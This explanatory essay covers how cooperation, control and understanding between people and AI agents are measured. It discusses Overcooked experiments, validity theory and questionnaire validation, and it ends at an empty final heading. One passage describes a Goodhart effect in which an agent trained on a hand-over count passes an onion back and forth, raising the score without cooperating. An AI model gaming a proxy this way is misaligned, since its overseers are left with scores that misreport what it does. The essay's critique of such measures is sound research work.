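# Why measures of human-machine cooperation can miss what they are meant to measure

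## What do researchers measure when they say a person and a machine cooperate?

Researchers in human-machine cooperation study people working with software agents, robots and other automated systems on a shared task. They want machines that are good partners, so they need a way to tell a good partnership from a bad one. One of their most popular test environments is Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together.

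Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game for research. A person and a computer program each control one cook in a kitchen laid out as a grid of tiles. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with what is in front of it, for example by taking an onion from a dispenser or setting one down on a counter. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, transfer it to a dish and carry the dish to the serving area. Each soup they serve adds 20 points to their shared score, and the aim is to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out.

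A pair that finishes with 100 points has served five soups, and the score measures nothing else. The two may have divided the labour well, or the person may have done all the cooking while the program stood in a corner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that both kinds of game can earn similar scores, and that a person who makes up for an idle partner will make that partner look better than it is.

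Whether one cook can do everything depends on the floor plan. In the layout that Carroll and colleagues call Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. In their Counter Circuit layout, a player can carry each onion the long way round to the pot or pass it across the counter to the other player. Passing is more efficient, but it fails if the partner does not pick the onions up. Forced Coordination involves required cooperation, because the team cannot finish the task unless both partners contribute, while Counter Circuit involves non-required cooperation, because one partner could finish it alone. Biswas and colleagues take these terms from earlier work by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati.

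Carroll and colleagues used the points a team collected over 400 time steps as "a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that a high score in this game requires good coordination. That holds in the Forced Coordination layout, at least in the minimal sense that every soup needs both players. It is less safe to assume in Counter Circuit, where a team can score points while one cook stands idle.

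### Constructs, proxies and two bits of statistics

Measurement theorists call cooperation a construct, meaning a property that researchers want to know about but cannot observe directly. A recording of an Overcooked game shows onions, soups and two cooks moving about, and a researcher has to infer from it whether the cooks cooperated. The observable quantity that the researcher uses in place of the construct is called a proxy. Here, the proxy is the team's points.

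Researchers also have to infer trust, because they cannot see it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) call it a latent variable for this reason, and warn that a study may capture a different facet of trust from the one its designers had in mind. The model they use separates a person's opinion that a machine is competent, the person's willingness to depend on it, and the act of handing it a job. Researchers often fail to distinguish between the three.

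Researchers judge a proxy partly by its reliability, which is the share of the differences in its scores that is not random error. If thirty teams each play one game, their scores will differ partly because some teams are better and partly because of luck, such as a collision in a narrow passage or a moment's distraction. Statisticians measure the spread of the scores by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If four fifths of the variance comes from lasting differences between the teams and one fifth from luck, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers can't observe that split directly, so they estimate it, for instance by having the same teams play again and checking how closely the two sets of scores match.

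High reliability is good news about noise and about nothing else. A tape measure gives very reliable figures for the players' heights, and height is not cooperation. (Questionnaires sometimes ask whether a machine partner is "reliable" in the everyday sense of dependable. That is a question about the partner, and the reliability of the answers is a further matter.)

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two scores rise and fall together across a set of people or teams. Suppose four teams made 2, 4, 6 and 8 hand-overs, and the human members rated their machine partners 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 7. Each extra pair of hand-overs goes with one extra rating point, so the correlation is +1. If the ratings were in the opposite order, it would be −1. If they were 4, 6, 6 and 4, it would be exactly 0, even though the ratings visibly rise and then fall, because the usual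 correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Real data nearly always fall between these cases. A correlation also doesn't show which score influences the other, or whether a third factor, such as experience with video games, raises both.

### Three kinds of proxy

Kohn and colleagues sort measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones, and treat outcomes as a separate step that follows behaviour. Without the physiological measures, their scheme also works well for cooperation, control and understanding. A behavioural measure is a proxy that researchers compute from what people or machines do. A perception score is a self-report measure based on people's questionnaire answers about the machine, the team or themselves. An outcome measure is based on what the team achieved.

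| Construct | Behavioural measure | Perception score | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Onions that one partner passes and the other uses | Rating of how cooperative the machine seemed | Points the team earned |
| Control | Share of the person's attempts to stop the machine that succeed | Rating of how much in control the person felt | Machine errors that went on to cause damage |
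| Understanding | How often the person correctly predicts the machine's next action | Rating of how well the person thinks they understand the machine | Accuracy of the decisions that person and machine reach together |

Studies often collect more than one kind of measure. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), for example, reports both game scores and ratings on a seven-point scale from people who played Overcooked with a machine partner. There are reasons to doubt that the scores and ratings measure the same thing.

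Researchers can use a behavioural measure without asking anyone for an opinion, but it records an act without the reason for it. Idle time is a common behavioural measure in this research. A cook who stands still for ten steps gets the same count whether they have lost track of the game or are keeping a narrow passage clear for a partner with a full dish.

Perception scores come closest to capturing the person's experience, which for some purposes is what researchers want to measure. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* that their two questionnaires are meant to measure how cooperation feels to the person, not its outcomes. Such scores mislead only when someone treats them as a measure of what the machine did.

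Sponsors and employers usually care about outcomes, but outcome measures combine the effects of several factors, so a very good machine can raise the result even when the person and machine cooperate very poorly. Carroll and colleagues point out that when teams of people and AI systems did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, the advantage may have come from the machine's individual skill, with coordination adding little. Kohn and colleagues similarly treat outcomes as the joint product of how accurate the system is and how much the user trusts it.

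### What the constructs mean

Control and understanding are the easier two to define. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that designers must give automated agents two properties from the beginning: observability, which lets users see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and directability, which lets users redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. These properties correspond fairly well to what researchers usually mean by a person's understanding and control. A person understands a machine to the extent that they grasp what it is doing and can anticipate it, and has control to the extent that they can change its course when they want to.

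Both of these are capacities, and people can have a capacity without using it. A driver on an empty, straight road hardly touches the steering wheel but is still in control of the car. So a log in which the person never overrode the machine is equally consistent with a person who had full control but no reason to intervene and a person whose override button did nothing.

Cooperation is harder, because at least two well-developed theories define it and they disagree about what it is.

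Joint activity theory grew out of research on conversation. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Herbert Clark's account of how two people converse to cover teamwork in general. It set two conditions for a joint activity: the parties must intend to work together, and what each one does must depend on what the other does. On this view, two researchers who each write half a paper and then put the halves together have worked in parallel, not jointly. The parties don't strictly need a shared goal, since drivers in heavy traffic coordinate while heading for different places.

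Klein and colleagues then list what partners need for joint activity to go well. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners share and know they share. The idea comes from Clark and Brennan (1991). *Grounding in Communication* gives the example of a piano duet, in which the players have to agree on the piece and also time their entrances and adjust to each other's tempo. Interpredictability means that each partner can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them, so each has a duty to be predictable. Directability here is mutual, so each partner can redirect the other as conditions change.

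One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home from a party and wants to follow Alice, who does. If Alice has agreed to this, she slows down, stops at lights she might have rushed through and avoids a complicated short cut. If nobody has told her, the two cars are just on the same road, and Bob may well lose sight of hers.

Evolutionary biologists study a different puzzle, which is why so many organisms spend effort on others when natural selection favours those that look after their own reproduction. In the simplest models, a cooperator gives something up so that another individual benefits, while a defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. Bacteria can cooperate in this sense, because it requires no shared knowledge or prediction.

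The phrase "a cost borne for another's benefit" needs correcting, though. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. This definition does not require a net cost to the actor, who may also gain overall. It does exclude accidental by-products. Elephant dung benefits dung beetles, but West and colleagues do not call producing it cooperation, because elephants did not evolve to produce dung for the beetles' benefit. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, apply the same rule to bacteria that live on each other's waste. Biologists also use the term in other ways. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* sets this definition beside another, on which individuals cooperate when they act together to achieve a shared goal.

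Suppose a person and a program play three games in the Counter Circuit kitchen. In the first, the person cooks and serves every soup while the program idles. The person has cooperated on the cost-and-benefit definition, because the person bears all the effort and the program collects the same points. Under joint activity theory they did not cooperate, because nothing either of them did depended on the other. In the second game, the two pass onions across the counter because it saves both of them walking. This is close to a model joint activity, but it barely qualifies on the strict cost-and-benefit definition, because neither player gives anything up. West and colleagues could still count it if each player passes partly for the other's sake. In the third game, the program drops an onion on the counter to free its hands for a dish, and the person happens to find the onion useful. Neither theory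 counts this as cooperation, but a simple tally of hand-overs does.

The biological definition is also awkward to apply to a game like this one, because biologists count costs and benefits in offspring over a lifetime, and a program has no offspring. Points can't replace them, because every point goes to both players and neither can sacrifice any to the other. A researcher applying the definition has to count the cost in something else, perhaps time or effort, and choosing that unit is already a decision about what to measure.

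Attig and colleagues built a questionnaire scale on each theory, and the items differ accordingly. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale, based on joint activity theory, has people rate the machine as a partner within a single stretch of work, including whether it makes its state and intentions visible, seems to know its own limits and responds to guidance. Their Teaming Perception Scale, based on evolutionary cooperation theory, covers what each side contributed, how each supported the other and whether the person felt part of a team. Although both scores would be labelled "cooperation", a machine could plausibly do well on the first scale and badly on the second, for example by being perfectly clear and steerable while leaving the person to do most of the work.

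### Poor from the start, or sound until somebody optimises it

A measure can be poor even before anyone tries to raise the score. In the Counter Circuit layout, for example, one cook can earn points alone, so points are a poor measure of cooperation in the joint-activity sense.

A measure can also be sound until somebody optimises it. Suppose people playing Counter Circuit pass onions only when it helps, so the number of passes closely tracks their cooperation. Then an experimenter starts paying them for each pass, or a programmer trains an agent to raise the count. Passing one onion back and forth across the counter now earns as much reward as passing onions that go into the pot, so the count is no longer a good measure of cooperation. This is a Goodhart effect, in which the link between a proxy and its construct weakens once people select for the proxy or optimise it.

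Both problems can affect the team's score in Overcooked research. Biswas and colleagues describe a family of leading agents whose designers use the team's points to train the agents and then as the main evidence that they cooperate. If one of these agents scores well in the Counter Circuit kitchen without cooperating, points may never have tracked cooperation there, or they may have tracked it among untrained players until agents learned to score without cooperating. The final score is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how points and cooperation were related before anyone trained an agent on the points.

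## What must be true for a score to measure cooperation, control or understanding?

To find out whether points tracked cooperation in the Counter Circuit kitchen, a researcher needs another measure of cooperation to compare them with. Useful hand-overs and the players' opinions are candidates, but they are proxies too, and neither is obviously better than the points. Psychologists had the same problem measuring anxiety and intelligence, and much of the theory of validity comes from their attempts to deal with it.

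*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests how well workers handle blocks. The employer only cares whether the scores predict something useful on the job, so criterion validity is enough, meaning that the scores agree with an independent standard such as later performance. Construct validity matters when no available standard fully captures what the researcher wants to measure, as is usually the case with cooperation, control and understanding.

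### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the system of laws that connect it to other things, which they call a nomological network. Some laws connect one construct to another, and others connect a construct to something observable, for example that people who understand a machine can predict its next move. At least some laws must involve something observable, or no evidence could count against the theory. To validate a score, a researcher assumes that it measures the construct, works out from the network what the score should and should not correlate with, and then collects data to check.

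Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating, but not that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure how much students care about academic success. They then add more imaginary findings. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. If X measured concern for academic success, it should have correlated with those last two, so the negligible correlations make it fairly safe to reject that explanation.

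Joint activity theory gives a rough set of predictions for how a measure of cooperation should behave. If a rating measures how cooperative a machine is in that theory's sense, it should go up when the machine makes its next move clear and down when the machine ignores attempts to redirect it. It should change much less when the machine simply gets faster at its own part of the job, because otherwise the rating could be measuring skill rather than cooperation.

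A researcher can start this process with very poor measures. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. The column then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually developed a theory of why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this a bootstraps effect. It offers some hope for cooperation research, where the first standard may have to be as crude as an observer's opinion.

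A drawback of this approach is that a failed prediction is ambiguous. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl let the test's developer choose which explanation to pursue before knowing which is right, but they tell users not to use the test until someone has settled the question.

People with different theories of what a test measures also can't rely on the same validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. Measures of cooperation already have this problem, because joint activity theorists and evolutionary biologists would accept different evidence.

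In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that psychologists widely use the term "construct validity" but few do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Several constructs, measured in several ways

Two questionnaires can correlate just because both are questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite Edward Thorndike's 1920 observation that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63. The qualities themselves are unlikely to be so closely related. Thorndike attributed the correlation to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences every separate rating.

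Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both contribute to differences in people's scores. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Here is a small table with invented numbers. Two hundred people each play a kitchen game with a machine, then rate how cooperative the machine was and how well they understood it. The researcher also counts the onions that one partner passed and the other used, and records how often each person correctly predicted the machine's next move.

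| | Cooperation, rating | Understanding, rating | Cooperation, behaviour | Understanding, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, rating | (0.90) | | | |
| Understanding, rating | 0.65 | (0.88) | | |
| Cooperation, behaviour | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Understanding, behaviour | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and all four are respectable. The values 0.30 and 0.35 show how well two different methods agree when they measure the same construct. Campbell and Fiske want these values to be clearly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Such agreement is evidence of convergent validity. The two methods should have as little as possible in common, whereas reliability is measured by repeating nearly the same procedure.

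Those two correlations should then be higher than 0.15 and 0.12, the correlations between measures that share neither a construct nor a method, and they are. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed this requirement, even though it sounds easy to meet.

A stricter test compares these correlations with those between different constructs measured by the same method. A rating of cooperation should correlate more strongly with a behavioural measure of cooperation than with a rating of something else. Here it doesn't, since 0.30 is far below 0.65. The two behavioural measures pass, because the correlation between them, 0.25, is lower than both 0.30 and 0.35. These comparisons test discriminant validity, which a measure has when it distinguishes between constructs that are supposed to be distinct.

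The size of the drop points to the culprit. Cooperation and understanding correlate at 0.65 when both scores are ratings, and at 0.15 or less when one is a rating and the other is behavioural. The behavioural measures are a little noisier, which accounts for a small part of the difference. Most of the 0.65 probably comes from the questionnaire. (Campbell and Fiske have one more requirement, that the constructs should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the methods, but checking it takes at least three constructs.)

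A researcher who used only the questionnaires would have three of these ten numbers: 0.90, 0.88 and 0.65. From those, the researcher might conclude that both scales were excellent and that the study had found something interesting about cooperation and understanding.

Real tables can look worse. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reprint, 57 people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview, as if people had a general attitude to authority. But attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at −0.10 with the same attitude measured by a checklist of traits. Some of this mismatch is noise, because the checklist's reliability for this attitude was only 0.34, but the 0.64 would have looked like a finding on its own. Marsh et al. are extending Campbell and Fiske's method for current research.

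### Leaving something out and letting something in

A score can miss part of what it is meant to measure, and it can be affected by unrelated factors. The psychologist Samuel Messick called these problems construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A count of passed onions has both problems as a measure of cooperation, because it leaves out other ways of helping and depends partly on the floor plan.

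In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) drew on Messick and the older psychologists to bring these ideas into computing. They think computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into numbers. A good operationalization, in their account, measures "those—and only those" observable properties related to the construct.

One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where models select patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health problems. The programmes are for patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict future care costs instead. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had very different costs from white patients with comparable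 needs. A model like this can predict costs extremely well and still select the wrong people, and an engineer who checks only the accuracy of its predictions will not notice.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between measures can give a false sense of security. COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other systems that rely on arrests, but that correlation would not reveal errors caused by crimes that lead to no arrest or by arrests of people who committed no crime. Similarly, a new questionnaire about machine teammates may agree with an old one because both have the same fault.

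They also argue that fairness is an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting theories of what it is. Disputes over which formula measures fairness are often disputes over those theories. They ask researchers to state which theory a measure operationalizes, not to settle the theory first. A paper that reports a "cooperation score" without doing this leaves readers to guess which theory of cooperation the score reflects.

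*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to a newer practice in AI evaluation, the use of large language models as judges that grade text or behaviour. If a researcher had a language model read the kitchen logs and grade each team's cooperation, the grades would need the same checks as any other measure. The researcher would need to check whether the model gives the same log the same grade a week later, whether its grades agree with other measures of cooperation, and whether they predict anything that cooperation ought to predict.

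### Does cooperation have to exist and cause the score?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler criterion than a network. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes the mercury expand. Correlations with other things may help a researcher find out whether a test is valid, but they don't make it valid.

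McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, uses the two conditions to sort measuring devices. For some devices, there is good evidence that both conditions hold. For others, the attribute probably exists, but nobody can be sure that it causes the reading to change. For the rest, it isn't clear that the attribute exists, and if it doesn't, no device could measure it.

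This view and the network view can disagree about the same scale. Suppose researchers test ten machines in the Counter Circuit kitchen and ask people to rate how cooperative each one is. Unknown to the researchers, people base their ratings entirely on the final points, which in this kitchen depend almost entirely on how efficiently the machine cooks by itself. The teams that built the most skilful machines also happened to take the most care over cooperation, so those machines pass more onions and signal more clearly. The ratings will therefore correlate with passing and signalling, as joint activity theory predicts.

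On the network view, the evidence so far supports the scale. On Borsboom's view, the scale is not a valid measure of cooperation, because a programmer could make one of the machines far more cooperative without changing its rating, as long as its cooking stayed the same. Cronbach and Meehl would reply that they count experiments as evidence, and that an experiment that changed only cooperation would show that the scale doesn't measure it. But until somebody runs that experiment, the two views give different answers.

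The two views can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose people's ratings do respond to cooperation, but the researchers' theory wrongly holds that good partners pass often, when in this kitchen they mostly stay out of each other's way. The ratings then don't correlate with passing as predicted. Cronbach and Meehl would have users put the scale aside until someone finds out why. Borsboom and colleagues would say the scale was valid all along, although nobody was in a position to know that.

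Cooperation may also not exist as a single attribute. The word may just be a heading for clear signalling, shared effort and willingness to take direction. Cronbach and Meehl would still accept it as a construct, since they allow constructs that do little more than summarise which observations go together. Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to exist, so a researcher who accepts their view would do better to measure signalling, effort and willingness separately.

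Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how it relates to other attributes. For a rating of cooperation, researchers could change how clearly a machine signals while holding everything else fixed, or ask people what they were thinking of when they chose their answer. This approach is demanding, but it would have caught the faulty scale in the ten-machine example.

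### One validation from start to finish

Attig and colleagues validated their two scales in three studies with 409 people. In one, 94 students played the card game Hanabi with different partners. In another, 182 people checked encyclopedia articles for errors with the help of four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale began with 15 statements, such as "the agent was dependable", each of which people rate from 1 to 6. Its internal consistency, meaning how strongly the answers to the different statements go together, averaged 0.93. The figure is Cronbach's alpha, a standard way to estimate reliability from a single sitting. If k is the number of statements and r the average correlation between them, then in its simplest form:

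alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the 14 statements in the final scale, an alpha of 0.93 requires an average correlation between statements of only about 0.49. Three statements with the same average correlation would give an alpha of about 0.74. So a high alpha comes partly from asking many questions, and a researcher can infer from it that the answers have something in common, but not what they have in common.

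Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can lower validity. A scale made of fourteen rewordings of "the agent was dependable" would be highly consistent but would leave out most of joint activity theory. Attig and colleagues avoided this by writing statements for eight separate characteristics of a good partner. They dropped one statement, about whether the agent could recognise that it and the person had different approaches to the goal, because it fitted poorly with the others and people were unsure how to answer it. Those are fair reasons, but the final scale no longer covers noticing that a partner has a different plan, which is quite a large part of working together.

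The main test of whether the scale could distinguish good partners from bad ones used the card game Hanabi. Players build sequences of cards together, but can't see their own cards and must rely on limited hints from each other. Each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent whose rules came from human play, and two with an agent that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. Attig and colleagues predicted that students would rate the human as most cooperative and the learned agent as least, and the ratings matched this prediction.

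| Average rating, 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming Perception Scale: Team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming Perception Scale: Partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming Perception Scale: Self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The gap between the two agents is large, and its absence would have been strong evidence against the scale, but it has more than one possible explanation. Agents that learn with a single partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else, so people may have marked the learned agent down for playing badly. Players found out whether their partner was a person or a machine after the games but before they filled in the questionnaire, so some of the smaller gap of 0.4 points between the human and the rule-based agent could be a reaction to the label.

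The correlations raise the same doubt about skill. Across the Hanabi and chatbot studies, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale correlated at about 0.74 on average with ratings of the partner's competence, which means the two scores share about 55% of their variance (the square of the correlation). Attig and colleagues expected a strong correlation because a partner who can't do the job can't contribute much to it, and their theory treats competence as part of being a good partner. But if cooperation is defined as separate from competence, at least half of what the scale picks up is something else. Attig and colleagues had expected weaker correlations with perceived warmth and usefulness, but these were still high, at 0.57 and 0.53.

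Part of this may be common method bias, the tendency of scores to correlate because researchers collected them in the same way. The same people answered all these questionnaires in one session, mostly by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. Someone who is in a good mood, or who tends to agree with any statement, will score high on everything. So will someone who liked the agent and let that affect all their answers, or who wanted to answer consistently. Attig and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated some of their correlations, and they suggest giving the questionnaires at different times. They filled in the part of the traits-by-methods table where every score is a rating, but did not report the correlations between ratings and behaviour, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.74 would remain if the methods differed.

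The Teaming Perception Scale has three parts. "Team" and "Partner" ratings fell sharply with the learned agent. "Self" ratings, where people agree or disagree with statements like "I supported the agent", hardly changed. The internal consistency of "Self" was also poor, averaging 0.55 and dropping to 0.37 with the learned agent. "Team" also has only three statements, but its consistency averaged 0.91.

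Attig and colleagues suggest that people may think of themselves as cooperative whoever they are playing with. They also point out that Hanabi doesn't let anyone opt out of cooperating, so people may have contributed about equally in all three conditions and reported this accurately. On Borsboom's view, a valid measure should give the same score across conditions if the attribute doesn't change. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of what each player did. In the chatbot study, where people were freer to choose how much effort to put in, the "Self" answers were more consistent with one another, which gives some support to the idea that the problem lay in the game.

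Attig and colleagues deliberately chose the trip planner as a borderline case. They did not use the Teaming Perception Scale with it because it has too little agency to count as a teammate. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale still reached an alpha of 0.91, which they take as a sign that the scale remains usable with simpler systems. The high alpha could also mean that the scale measures general satisfaction, which people can feel about a trip planner as easily as about a card partner. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.64 with how acceptable drivers found the planner, which is consistent with both interpretations.

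### What can a user of the scale claim?

Suppose a developer has two versions of a kitchen agent, and people rate the old one 3.2 and the new one 4.0 on the Perceived Cooperativity Scale. According to Cronbach and Meehl, researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test, not the test itself, so the developer has to examine each possible claim about the scores separately.

If the scale behaves with the developer's players as it did in Hanabi, and the gap is too large to be chance, the developer can reasonably claim that people found the new version more cooperative. Borsboom and colleagues would probably accept this too, since it is fairly safe to assume that a person's impression of a partner exists, and that impression very plausibly causes the answers.

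Claiming that the new version cooperates more is a much bigger step. The machine's conduct would have to cause the impression, which could plausibly come from its skill, its friendliness or the final points instead. The developer could rule out skill by comparing two versions that play equally well alone.

The developer also cannot promise that teams will do better with the new version, or that people will follow its suggestions more often. Attig and colleagues say that criterion validity has not yet been established, and they suggest checking scores against measures such as task performance, error rates and how often people override the AI. The "Self" ratings support even fewer conclusions, because a high score on them is not evidence that a person contributed more with one agent than with another.

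A study can report using "a validated scale" without showing that the scale measures what it is meant to measure. In *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue that evidence of validity is a proxy for the real goal of measuring something unobservable, and that this evidence gets worse when researchers treat it as a target. Researchers keep the kinds of evidence that are easy to read and report, such as an alpha above the usual threshold, and drop more awkward kinds, such as an argument about what the construct is. Higgins and colleagues call this proxy pruning.

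Psychologists around the world use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test to measure social ability. Researchers nearly always combine its 36 items into one score, and they often compare that score between populations. But studies in several languages have found that the items don't fit a single dimension well. In a review of many samples, about half of the internal consistency figures fell below the usual standard.

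Higgins and colleagues cite the American Psychological Association's advice to estimate reliability and validity again in each new sample where possible. Attig and colleagues' results support this advice, because their single-dimension model fitted most of their samples tolerably but fitted badly for the chatbot that added sources without being asked. They recommend a pilot study and warn that some statements may not apply everywhere. One is about whether the agent tried to solve problems that came up while the two were working together, and a player whose game went smoothly has no good way to answer it.

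## Does a high team score show that the partners cooperated?

Researchers who use Overcooked still judge their agents mainly by the team's points. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use the game to study how agents work with unfamiliar partners. In their experiment, 73 people played with six agents for 200 time steps each, and Zhang and colleagues compared the agents by average points and by ratings of qualities such as adaptability. Biswas and colleagues compared points like these with a measure based on what the partners did for each other.

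### Following one onion

Their measure uses STRIPS, a notation that planning researchers introduced in 1971. In STRIPS, an action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. For example, one precondition for putting an onion on a counter is that the counter is empty. The effects are that the onion is on the counter and the counter is no longer empty.

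Two actions by different players form an interdependence when the earlier action makes true what the later one needs:

facts that the giver's action makes true ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. An interdependence is constructive if it also meets two conditions. First, the object ends up in the goal, which in this game means in a soup that the team serves. Second, the object does not loop, meaning that the giver never gets it back in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

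Suppose a person in the Counter Circuit kitchen sets an onion on the counter at step 40, and the program picks it up at step 46. The two actions form an interdependence because the program could not have picked up the onion if it had not been there. The program puts the onion in the pot at step 50, two more onions follow, and somebody serves the soup before time runs out, so this counts as one constructive interdependence. If the program had put the onion back on the counter and the person had picked it up again, the exchange would have been a loop, which is not constructive. The hand-over would also not have counted as constructive if time had run out with the soup still in the pot.

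Neither test measures intention. If the program drops an onion only to free its hands and the person happens to cook it, that still counts as a constructive interdependence.

### Four agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens. Each agent's developers first produced a varied pool of artificial partners, then trained the agent to earn as many points as possible with them. The agents differ mainly in where the variety comes from. For example, MEP's developers added a bonus for diverse behaviour, while HSP's gave the artificial partners preferences for particular events in the game.

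The first test partner was a script that, in Counter Circuit, kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to pick up, cook and serve as soup. Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 36 points and 0.60 constructive interdependences, while a pair that stuck to the plan would have reached 4.425 interdependences. COLE didn't take up 89% of the script's openings, which are actions the agent could then build on, such as putting down an onion. HSP and FCP took up none and earned no points.

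The score did reveal those last two failures. In the same kitchen, HSP earned 120 points when its partner was a copy of itself and no points when its partner only brought onions. A score is more informative about an agent when the researcher fixes the partner's behavior, because the partner then can't make up for the agent's failures.

COLE and HSP each earned 120 points in Counter Circuit when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE's pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and HSP's only 1.82. At the usual 20 points per soup, both pairs served six soups. A researcher who saw only the scores could not tell that one pair passed things to each other more than five times as often. With simulated human partners, which Biswas and colleagues took from earlier work, the higher-scoring team passed less. HSP earned 160 points with these partners and averaged 4.5 constructive interdependences,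 while COLE earned 100 and averaged 7.52.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students as the human partners, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Most of the 36 had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 rounds and answered six questions after every round.

With these human partners, points and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination and at 0.19 in Counter Circuit. So the two measures shared about 66% of their variance in the first kitchen and under 4% in the second.

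Biswas and colleagues don't report how many games or people the 0.19 is based on, so its precision is unclear. They analysed 169 questionnaire answers from this kitchen. If the correlation came from 169 independent games, the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 0.04 to 0.33. If they first averaged the games for each of the 31 people, it would run from about −0.18 to 0.51. At the top of that second range, points would be a mediocre but not useless measure of cooperation.

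The agents also left many of the openings that people gave them unused, from 70% for COLE to 98% for FCP in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues describe these as rejected attempts to cooperate, which is a fairly strong reading, because a person may put an onion down for some other reason. In Forced Coordination, where nobody can serve a soup without using what the partner hands over, the agents still left 37% to 41% of openings unused. Some onions on the counter were probably surplus, but the higher share in Counter Circuit suggests that the agents mostly ignored their partners' onions when they could fetch their own.

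### What did the people think?

After each round, participants rated statements about their partner from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. In Counter Circuit, the average was 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me". Both averages are slightly above neutral, and the differences are statistically significant. However, the test treats the 169 answers as independent even though each person gave several, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

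Biswas and colleagues compare these averages with the low counts of interdependence and conclude that people can feel that a partner is cooperating when the team isn't following a cooperative strategy. They did not correlate the ratings with the counts, even though they had both for the same rounds. The averages alone can't show whether the ratings depended on what the agent did. If people gave 4.5 in the half of the rounds where the agent used their onions and 2.1 in the other half, the ratings would follow the agent's behaviour perfectly, but the average would still be 3.3.

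The paper's only relevant comparison points mildly the other way. Among 24 people who rated partners in both kitchens, perceived responsiveness was higher in Forced Coordination, where interdependence was also higher. People may have noticed the hand-overs, or they may only have noticed which kitchen they were in.

### How much of the 0.81 comes from the floor plan?

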